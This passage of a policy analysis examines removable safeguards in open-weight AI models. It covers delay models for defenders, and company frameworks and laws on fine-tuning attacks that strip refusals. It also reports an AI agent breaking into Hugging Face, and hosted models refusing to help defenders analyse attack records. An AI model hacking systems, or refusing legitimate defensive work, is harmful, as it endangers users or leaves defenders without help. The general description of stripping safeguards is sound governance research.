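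But defenders can also download copies with the safeguard removed. If that also halves the protection they lose, the total recovers to about +0.24. Whether sharing ruins the case for a removable safeguard therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders are more willing to use a stranger's modified model. Criminals may be less cautious than a hospital's security team, which would worry about hidden changes and might need permission.

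Commey describes a real case of this kind of obstruction. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's staff asked hosted commercial models to help analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The case shows that refusals can block defenders when they most need help, but it doesn't show how much a safeguard in released weights would have hindered the team, because the refusals came from hosted models.

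Commey also ran a fuller version of the model, in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate harm. It compares four options: open release with safeguards, open release without them, keeping the AI model hosted, and giving it to selected defenders first. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent and open release without them in 6.8 per cent. With wider input ranges, the figures were 33.4 and 10.6 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities, but they suggest that removable safeguards can be worth having under a wide range of assumptions.

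The delay a safeguard provides is a good reason to include it in a model that the developer is going to release anyway, but a much weaker reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, since sophisticated attackers and many of the downloaders will still get the dangerous capabilities.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

The other use of a delay is preparation. Commey considers a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders receive a model before the developer publishes its weights. The window succeeds if they have put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. The chance of success is

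*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *τ* is the length of the window in years, *λ* is again the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish. The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute, however long that takes. The second part reduces it to allow for the end of the window.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year window then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Even an endless window would do hardly any better, because attackers usually find a substitute first. With his baseline values, in which defenders need about five months (*μ* = 2.5) and attackers about a year, a one-year window succeeds 70 per cent of the time. He assumed these rates too, so the two results mainly show how much a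 window's success depends on them.

The formula also gives a rough value for a delaying safeguard, if *τ* is the time until somebody shares a stripped copy and the safeguard doesn't stop defenders from using the model. At the baseline rates, a safeguard that lasts a week gives defenders about a 5 per cent chance of finishing first. The chance rises to 18 per cent for 30 days and 60 per cent for six months. The figures for short delays are probably too high, because the exponential assumption lets some defenders finish within days.

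Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It published them on 28 August, after what *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. At Commey's baseline rates, a two-week window would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. It can still help, since defenders can fix the worst flaws first, but they couldn't secure most of the world's software in two weeks.

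Defenders had a longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic considered the first able to build sophisticated attacks by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone just under five months later.

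In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers, who sell their discoveries to software companies, found fewer flaws in those firms' code and turned to other companies' code. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

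This is the best evidence that defenders can make good use of a few months, though the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws and attackers didn't exploit the additional ones. Attackers might otherwise have found some of those later, in which case the programme prevented an unknown number of attacks.

Smaller projects seem to have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that seven months into the programme the list contained 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had recorded only 217 as fixed. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer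 tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that the list leaves out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Both accounts may be right. A large firm with a security team can use a head start to fix flaws, while a volunteer with a thousand unread reports can't. Commey's model uses a single rate for all defenders, but the slowest may determine how much damage attackers can do, because so much software depends on their code.

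A fix also has to reach users. Software projects often publish the corrected code before they send out the update, and an attacker can study the correction to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 produced its attacks this way in Lee's tests of six Firefox releases. A project could respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which requires better release procedures but doesn't require finding more flaws.

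Defenders can also use AI to write fixes, but they still need skilled people to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from the first half of 2026 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, but a defender who rushes to install hundreds of unchecked fixes could create new flaws.

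Outside computer security, preparation probably takes longer. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon. Companies in many countries would have to change how they check customers, and governments might have to pass new laws. A safeguard that lasts a few weeks is worth almost nothing for this work. Even the two to seven months before a substitute appears may not be enough.

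A developer who wants to give defenders a particular amount of time can do so more dependably by publishing the weights later than by relying on a safeguard. If the developer holds the weights securely for six months, defenders get six months before anyone can strip the model's safeguards, although attackers may still find a substitute model. A safeguard that performed well in the laboratory might last six months or fail in a week, and the developer can't take the weights back if it fails. Holding back the weights also makes researchers and small companies wait. A delaying safeguard is most useful for preparation when it adds time after the weights have been held back, but defenders shouldn't plan on having that extra time.

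## How company frameworks and safety laws treat removable safeguards

The rules that developers follow when they release a model hardly distinguish between a safeguard that lasts a week and one that lasts six months, although the difference matters a great deal to defenders. Most large developers have put these rules in a frontier safety framework, a public policy that lists which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The comparison covers OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but not the French developer Mistral or any developer from mainland China, so it leaves out some of the main publishers of open weights.

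### Where safeguards enter the rating

Developers usually take two steps to decide whether to release a model, according to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. They first ask whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without further safeguards. If it does, they ask whether safeguards make it safe enough to release. Safeguards should count only in the second step.

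For the second step, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft asks whether they "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. A reviewer who expects a safeguard to hold for about a month has nowhere to record that estimate. They have to decide whether a month is "sufficient", and people outside the company may never learn that the decision depended on that estimate.

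Microsoft's wording could also let safeguards affect the first step. Its lowest rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as quoted by METR, covers a model that "does not respond to queries" about attacks with them. On a literal reading, a model that knew a great deal about these weapons but reliably refused to discuss them could get that rating. Its refusals would then have lowered the rating before anyone asked how easy they were to remove.

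Whether that happens depends on how hard the testers try to get past the refusals. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks, including Microsoft's, commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities. NVIDIA's framework does not, although NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models.

Thresholds usually specify whom the model would have to help. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's concerns "novice" actors. These are the people a removable safeguard is most likely to stop, so a company could argue that the safeguard keeps its model below the threshold. That argument holds only until someone shares a copy with the safeguard removed, and neither threshold makes clear whether novices who would download that copy count.

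### Meta's two ratings

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* deals with open weights more directly than OpenAI's current framework does. Version 2, from April 2026, replaced Meta's February 2025 framework. The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and describes threat scenarios for each, such as a small group of unskilled people succeeding at complex biological work.

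Testers typically assess a version of the model without safeguards. Two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, then assign one of three ratings:

- Moderate or lower, if the model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario.
- High, if releasing the model could substantially contribute to one.
- Critical, if even continuing to develop the model could do so, or if the model would be the essential factor in a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned form of release.

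Next, Meta adds safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. One of the two officials can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Meta may release a model rated high-risk only if the safeguards "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model".

Although there are three ratings, safeguards can get only one amount of credit, for lowering a model's rating from high to moderate. A safeguard that halves a model's risk but leaves its rating at high gets no credit, while one that barely lowers the rating to moderate gets as much as one that nobody could remove.

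Version 2 also makes safeguards more important. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to be rated critical. The main standard for both high and critical is now "substantially contribute", so more models should receive one of these ratings. Meta also changed the instruction for high-rated models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical ones from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". If more models need safeguards before release, and safeguards are enough to allow it, errors in judging safeguards will matter more.

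### How Meta allows for fine-tuning

Meta says if it is considering publishing a model's weights, it will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It may also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Meta's first rating of the model should therefore reflect at least some of what an attacker could achieve by changing the weights.

In computer security, a model's rating can depend on how Meta plans to release it. Testers give every model tools that might improve its hacking, and they also fine-tune it if it will be open-weight. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, is rated moderate or lower. One that reaches 75 per cent in any category is provisionally rated high until it has taken harder tests. Suppose a model's best category score is 70 per cent, and fine-tuning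 raises it to 80. Meta could offer the model as a hosted service straight away, but would have to do more testing before publishing its weights.

Meta also considers fine-tuning when it tests safeguards. It promises to consider "competent, incentivized adversaries", including, for open weights, people who can change the model "through continued training". The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against realistic attacks of this kind.

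The framework also says that Meta may consider monetary costs and other barriers to misuse, such as access to computing power or laboratories. This comes closest to recognising a safeguard that only delays removal, since the cost of removing it is one such barrier. But Meta gives no amounts, so while a reviewer could reasonably ignore a safeguard that costs $100 to remove and count one that costs $1 million, the framework offers no guidance on those in between.

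### Eighty per cent, or forty under attack

Meta's example of how well a safeguard should work for biology uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests for information that could support developing biological weapons. A model rated above moderate should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers try to get around its safeguards. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and may raise them for more capable models or riskier releases.

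On 1,000 questions, a model that barely passed would give 200 unsafe answers to ordinary requests and 600 under attack. A host may be able to tolerate this because it can close the account of someone who keeps trying, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. If each rewording of a question independently had a 60 per cent chance of getting an unsafe answer, three attempts would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording is more likely to refuse the next. Still, a model that answers safely 40 per cent of the time under attack gives less protection when attackers can try as often as they like.

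Meta doesn't specify whether the attacks in the example include fine-tuning. It refers only to "a typical adversarial attack portfolio", which could consist entirely of cleverly worded prompts. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta promises to consider people who retrain open weights, but it sets no pass mark for that case. It also promises that a report on each model will list and justify the attacks used, so readers should learn what it tested, though perhaps only after the release.

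Including fine-tuning would probably change the result for most models. Hossain and colleagues pushed all 21 models in TamperBench to high harmfulness scores, although those scores aren't the same as BioTIER's.

Whether a model passes could also depend on how Meta combines the results of different attacks. Meta asks for 40 per cent safe answers "against all adversarial attacks" in the portfolio, which could mean against each attack or on average across them. Suppose nine kinds of prompt attack each leave 60 per cent of the answers safe, and fine-tuning leaves none. The average is 54 per cent, so the model passes. If each attack is scored separately, the model fails on fine-tuning, the attack that matters most for open weights.

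Even if Meta included fine-tuning and scored it separately, someone would have to decide how much fine-tuning to use. A model might still answer safely 40 per cent of the time after 100 steps but never after 1,000. The pass mark doesn't specify how long the safeguard has to last, so whoever sets the testing budget would in effect decide how much delay is enough.

### From Muse Spark 1.2 to Muse Spark Open

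Meta promises to publish a preparedness report on the risks, tests and safeguards of each frontier model it releases. It also promises to update the report if new circumstances materially change its assessment, such as a move from closed deployment to open release. This is sensible because a safeguard that was adequate on Meta's own computers may have depended on monitoring, which Meta can't do when others run the model on theirs.

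In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own framework, which didn't require one at the time.

In October 2026, Meta made the kind of move its new rule describes, publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 together with software for fine-tuning the model (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the open version received additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card (the technical summary that accompanies the weights) and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

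Meta didn't say in the announcement whether the safeguards were still strong after fine-tuning. It also didn't say whether the model met the thresholds because of its safeguards or because it was not very dangerous without them. If Meta rated the model moderate risk before adding safeguards, the extra safety training was useful but needed no credit. If Meta rated it high risk, the release depended on a kind of safeguard that outside testers have usually removed within a few hundred training steps.

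Meta promises to update its reports "promptly", but if it publishes an evaluation after the weights, outsiders who find a mistake in it can't get the weights withdrawn. A rule for open releases could require developers to publish the full report before the weights.

Meta's announcement refers to the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the company may have renamed or replaced the April version. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary. If it does, Meta won't have to decide how much credit Muse Wonder's safeguards would deserve after an open release.

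### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI took a stricter approach when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Before publishing the weights, its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as they could, then judged the result. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

The researchers concentrated on biology and computer security. They trained one version of the model, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on hacking contests in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They then compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other companies' open-weight models on tests of dangerous abilities.

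Both versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This test gives credit to safeguards that survive a determined attack. Refusals earned none because the researchers had trained them away before rating the model. Data filtering could still earn credit, because the fine-tuned model would have scored lower if the researchers had been unable to replace the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered from the training data.

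That works only if the attack is strong enough. OpenAI's researchers had better training systems than almost any attacker, which makes their result more convincing than a quick test by a small team. But people can keep working on published weights for years, with better data and help from newer models. In its current framework, OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities. By that standard, the gpt-oss test couldn't establish the worst case named in the paper's title.

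Comparing a new model with other open-weight models can also let risk build up over successive releases. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between measuring risk against a fixed baseline and measuring only the risk that a new model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others release similar models anyway. Measuring only the added risk avoids this but can lead to "risk creep". If five developers in turn each release a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, each can call its own addition small, but the fifth model is about 28 per cent more dangerous than the one they started from.

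The choice of baseline also affects how much credit a safeguard can get for delaying removal. If a developer counts only added risk, a safeguard gets little credit once attackers have a substitute, but it can still get credit against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. OpenAI could therefore have released gpt-oss based on the o3 comparison alone.

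gpt-oss passed, so its release doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that refused dangerous requests as shipped but crossed the "High" threshold after fine-tuning. Thinking Machines used much the same procedure for its Inkling models in July 2026, and they passed too. Neither company has had to decide in public whether a safeguard that was hard to remove could justify releasing a model that failed.

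### OpenAI's current framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own purposes. The newer document doesn't mention open-weight releases or fine-tuning by outsiders, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to repeating the gpt-oss test.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company chooses safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", which would allow it to require stronger safeguards for open weights. If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The framework calls for safeguards proportionate to the level of risk, but it has no scale for comparing a safeguard that lasts a week with one that lasts a year.

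Two of OpenAI's other rules could be more useful for open weights. OpenAI leaves a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and could leave a larger one if it expected a safeguard to fail. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold". For an open-weight model, one obvious condition is that somebody removes the safeguards. If OpenAI recorded that condition with an estimate of when it will happen, reviewers would have to consider how long the safeguards will last.

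But much of the framework assumes that OpenAI keeps control of the model. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring after release to learn whether more safeguards are needed, and it may revise its safety report if further training materially changes a model's abilities. Neither measure covers copies that other people have downloaded and retrained.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Amazon

METR quotes the versions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks that were current in December 2025. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as abilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so a model's refusals shouldn't lower its initial rating. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards needed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a later assessment checks whether those safeguards are adequate.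 The thresholds METR quotes are the same for open and closed models.

That makes little difference to Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models. Google publishes the weights of a smaller family of models, Gemma, so it needs a policy for when a model it wants to release this way has abilities that cross a threshold.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared commit the company to protecting model weights from theft. Meta, for example, requires stronger access controls for models it rates high-risk to prevent tampering and theft. A thief would get the weights with the safety training still in them. If companies trusted that training to withstand tampering, they would have less reason to worry about misuse after a theft, though they would still want to protect their investment. If a stolen copy is dangerous because the thief could retrain it, it would be odd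 to treat a published copy of the same model as safe.

Amazon's test is stricter on paper. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon asks whether safeguards reduce the risk appropriately, for instance "by preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Outside tests suggest that no current safeguard in released weights prevents this when the attacker can fine-tune the model. Amazon could therefore publish the weights of a model that crossed one of its thresholds only if it read "reliable" or "malicious actors" very narrowly.

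When Amazon released Ergo in December, it told customers that open weights would let them customise the model with their own data (Amazon, 2026). Because Amazon promoted fine-tuning, the safety case for Ergo would be strongest if the model stayed below Amazon's thresholds even after hostile fine-tuning.

Mistral had less in place while preparing its earlier models. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that it had published a framework for filtering users' inputs but no further testing of dangerous abilities. Users can leave out such filters when they run an open-weight model like Mistral's Large 4, so the filters offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues concluded that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

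### The European Code of Practice

Laws increasingly govern company frameworks. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk, whether or not they publish the weights.

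The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply. Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The company frameworks start with a similar step.

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. It also requires companies to take account of how they release the model. A developer that signed the Code but tested an open-weight model only with prompts would find it hard to argue that it had complied. OpenAI's framework repeats the Code's words about release and distribution strategy but leaves out the fine-tuning example.

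The Code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand to be "sufficiently robust". No safeguard could survive unlimited fine-tuning, so requiring that would prevent companies from relying on any safeguard in released weights. Under a lower standard, the company and the regulator have to agree on how much resistance is enough. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for people bypassing or disabling safeguards. A regulator could use this requirement to give limited credit, accepting a delaying safeguard only when the remaining risk would be tolerable for some time after it failed.

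According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Documentation could include a durability label like the one for the filtered biology model, though the Code doesn't ask for one.

Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta publicly refused to sign it. Meta, whose framework covers attackers who retrain open weights in the most detail, has therefore not accepted the Code's wording on the subject. It must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways.

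### American guidance and California's law

Developers can choose to apply NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to open-weight models, but NIST's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, revised in January 2025, is more specific. NIST recommends that developers choose safeguards in proportion to the risk of misuse and leave a margin of safety before they deploy a model. It also notes that developers have very few ways to reverse a release of weights. These are good reasons to be cautious about a safeguard of uncertain durability, but NIST doesn't specify how much credit such a safeguard should get, and its guidance is voluntary.

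California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also explain how they review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers publishing weights.

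California's law lets each developer decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. One company could give removable safeguards full credit and another could give them none, and both would comply if they described their approach and followed it. The law does make it risky for a company to publish one rule and apply another.

Precise commitments are easier to enforce under such a law than vague ones. If a company promised that a model would answer safely 40 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, an investigator could repeat the test, but would struggle to prove that a safeguard was not "sufficient". Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their wording general, or to call their figures illustrative, as Meta does.

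In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reviewed government rules elsewhere and found few aimed specifically at open-weight models. They found no enforceable framework for developing or releasing these models in the United States and no targeted one in the United Kingdom. China's rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

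The table compares the main rules, along with the gpt-oss test, which was a decision about one model.

| Rule or decision | Treatment of open weights | Credit for a safeguard that only delays removal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 | Meta fine-tunes the model when rating it and considers attackers who retrain it | Full credit if the risk falls to moderate or lower, otherwise none; Meta may consider attackers' costs |
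| OpenAI, current framework | Safeguards depend on the form of release; no mention of open weights | No scale; a safeguard is sufficient or it isn't |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss test | OpenAI rated the model after hostile fine-tuning | None for refusals; some for data filtering if its effect survived |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as of December 2025 | Same capability thresholds as for closed models | None in the first rating; the company then judges whether safeguards are adequate |
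| Amazon | Same general test of whether safeguards are appropriate | None, unless the safeguard prevents malicious actors from reliably using the ability |
| EU Code of Practice | Names fine-tuning attacks and considers the form of release | No scale; a safeguard must be "sufficiently robust", with a safety margin |
| NIST draft guidance | Warns that a release is hard to reverse | No scale; recommends a margin of safety |
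| California's SB 53 | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Left to the developer, who must publish its approach and follow it |

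## How export controls treat locks and disabled functions

Export officials have long dealt with products that have a dangerous function the maker has locked or switched off but the buyer might restore. Some of their rules treat the locked product more leniently than the unlocked one, even when the lock can be removed. A government that wanted to control exports of dangerous model weights, but spare those with durable safeguards, would probably start from these rules.

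### How an export control works

Governments publish lists of goods, software and technology that could help a foreign military or a weapons programme. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list for products that also have civilian uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A licence covers particular transactions and can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale without permission.

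Entries on the export control list usually describe products by what they can do. For one common type of encryption, BIS's *Encryption Outline* sets the threshold for control at keys longer than 56 bits. Technical notes exempt some products because their dangerous function is limited. BIS's *Decontrol*, for example, lists an exemption for smart cards whose encryption works only for certain permitted uses. Exporters normally classify their own products, so a note works best when its condition is easy to measure.

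But exporters have to check whether an item is publicly available before they look at any of these notes. BIS's *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality* puts this check before the analysis of what the item's encryption does. Publicly available encryption generally falls outside BIS's rules, whether or not it is locked.

### Cameras slowed to nine frames a second

Thermal cameras form pictures from heat, so they are useful to both building inspectors and soldiers at night. American export rules are more lenient towards cameras that produce at most nine frames a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves about three metres between frames, which makes the camera a poor gunsight but doesn't matter to an inspector looking for heat leaking through a wall.

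These slow cameras come under a less strict entry than faster ones, according to Base's *ECCN 6A993*, an unofficial copy of the list. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its rules, exporters can still need a licence for a slow camera if they know, or officials have told them, that the buyer intends certain uses.

The exporter checks the frame rate, but the condition doesn't cover how hard the limit is to remove. BIS dealt with removal separately in May 2009, when it imposed a licence requirement on software that increases a camera's frame rate. A company that legally exported a slow camera would therefore need a licence to send the customer software that speeds it up.

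This approach works because such a program has hardly any other purpose. Fine-tuning software has many harmless uses, so requiring a licence for it would obstruct nearly everyone who adapts a model. A hazardous biology dataset is more like the camera program, because few people need one and an attacker might need it to undo data filtering. A government could control exports of such datasets without affecting most users, though the control would fail once someone posted a good dataset online.

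### Encryption that waits for a key

Some products leave the factory with strong encryption that the customer can't use until the maker enables it. The maker might do so with a licence key linked to the serial number or with a digitally signed certificate. BIS calls this "cryptographic activation", and the mechanism must be specific to one copy of the product or to one customer. Until activation, the product stays outside the main encryption entry.

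The key has its own entry, which covers items designed to raise another product's encryption to the controlled level. A manufacturer can therefore ship the same locked equipment to many countries and deal with the encryption controls when a customer asks for the key. BIS explains that the exemption used to be a separate note and moved into the main entry, with no change in scope, after international changes in 2016.

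The exporter usually decides whether the product qualifies, and BIS's definition sets no minimum time that the lock must resist attack. If a customer forged a key, the encryption would be active and the exemption would no longer apply, but the equipment would already be abroad. BIS can probably tolerate that because anyone can download strong encryption for free, so a broken lock gives the customer little they couldn't get elsewhere. The exemption is therefore weak support for trusting a lock on something that has no substitute.

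The wording would also exclude most AI safeguards. BIS asks whether the encryption can be used without the maker activating it. A user can undo refusal training without a key from the developer, so by that standard the model's dangerous ability is already active. The case is better for a model trained on filtered data because some of the ability is missing, but the user can try to add it without the developer's help.

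### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

Japan gives locks more credit than these American rules do. Computer-controlled machine tools can cut parts for cars or for nuclear weapons programmes, so Japanese exporters need licences for the more precise ones. The buyer signs a pledge about how and where it will use the machine. Many machines also have a relocation detector, which disables the machine after it is moved until someone enters a password.

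A 2010 notice on prior consent from METI, Japan's trade ministry, let buyers move a machine fitted with a relocation detector within the same country without the usual consent procedure, provided that its owner and user stayed the same. Exporters still needed a licence. The manufacturer had to guarantee that the device would detect a move to another factory, another building on the same site or even another floor. It also had to control the password and get the exporter's agreement whenever a user asked for the password. The exporter would then check whether the user was keeping the pledge.

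The detector locks the machine after a move, and an honest user has to contact the manufacturer to get it running again, so the manufacturer learns of the move. A dishonest user might try to bypass the detector instead, and the notice doesn't set a minimum time that it must withstand an engineer's attempts.

According to CISTEC (2015), a Japanese centre for information on security-related trade, METI began requiring detectors in March 2014 on machines that dealers buy before they have a customer. METI applied the requirement to a group of destinations because dealers kept breaking their pledges. CISTEC thought it reasonable that detectors had made these sales possible to countries such as China and India. But it asked METI to drop the requirement for seven other destinations, including Singapore and Vietnam, arguing that the device made small lathes uncompetitive and that some companies had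 to send staff from Japan to enter a password.

This is the closest precedent for a release of open weights, since a government allowed a sale partly because of the lock, even though the final user was not yet known. But METI still knew who the dealer was. METI's instructions for licence applications (2012, December 2020 version) generally require the exporter of a machine with no confirmed user to seek METI's consent when the dealer wants to resell it. Exporters must also report any broken pledges they discover, and METI may publish the names of users who break them.

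Manufacturers also rely on people to check the machines. *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), from the Japanese machine-tool builders' association (JMTBA), asks staff who visit a factory on other business to confirm that the machine is still there and unaltered, and to find out whether another company in the same building does military work. JMTBA's advice to users, *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), warns that moving or reselling a machine without consulting the supplier may stop it from running.

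In 2021, JMTBA and CISTEC asked METI not to count an unauthorised move, sale or re-export as a broken pledge if the detector had disabled the machine. The exporter would send photographs of the whole machine, the locked control panel and the serial number. The two groups argued that a machine that can't cut anything poses no security risk. That is true when the photographs are taken, but the argument doesn't address how long the machine will stay disabled if whoever has it is determined to use it.

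Detectors don't guarantee that every machine stays where it should, even when they are widely used. DMG Mori (2024), a large manufacturer, denied taking part in illegal exports to Russia but couldn't rule out that third parties had delivered its machines or parts there. It said it was expanding the use of devices that stop a machine from working after an unauthorised move. On its export-control page, the company says it equips all its machines with GPS-based relocation detection.

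### Weapons built to slow down copying

The US military counts delay as a benefit. Its anti-tamper programme protects the most sensitive technology in weapons, which other countries could study to copy the weapons or defend against them. Under the Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended 2020), the programme's purpose is to "prevent or delay exploitation" of that technology, both in weapons for export and in those for US use.

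A partial defence makes sense here because an enemy may capture the weapon and take it apart in its own laboratory, where no guards will interrupt. If that takes five years instead of one, the United States has four more years to use the original and develop a replacement. A developer who releases open weights is in a similar position, since they can't watch the attacker but can still benefit from the delay.

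The directive sets no standard number of months. The amount of protection depends on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the weapon is likely to be. Military departments must arrange evaluations independent of the programme building the weapon. The Air Force, which runs the anti-tamper effort for the whole defence department, must confirm before export that the weapon meets the requirements. If someone tampers with an exported system, defence officials can change the policy on international sales.

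These checks are much stricter than an exporter's own measurement of a camera, but they took time to establish. The department adopted an anti-tamper policy in 1999. In 2004 the congressional auditor GAO found that programme managers were struggling even to identify which technologies were critical, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). A reviewer of model weights would face the same problem, because nobody can point to where a model holds its knowledge of biological weapons as an engineer can point to a chip.

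A weapon with anti-tamper protection is still subject to export controls. The directive presents the protection as a way to support sales to foreign governments while protecting American technology, so there is normally an approved buyer. The protection guards against misuse by that buyer or by someone who takes the weapon from them. A developer who cites this programme as a reason to credit delay would therefore be relying on a safeguard that was designed to work alongside others.

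### What American rules have covered for model weights

In January 2025, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the first American export rule to control model weights directly. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs would reach. Exporting their weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

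The rule left out published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. As a result, a developer with a model above the threshold could need a licence to send a private copy to one hospital abroad, but would not need one to publish the same weights worldwide.

Safeguards also made no difference under the threshold, which was based on the computing used in training. A model trained on carefully filtered data would have had the same status as one trained with every hazardous document left in, if their training runs were the same size. This made the rule easy to apply, because developers know roughly how much computing they use and don't have to test the model by attacking it.

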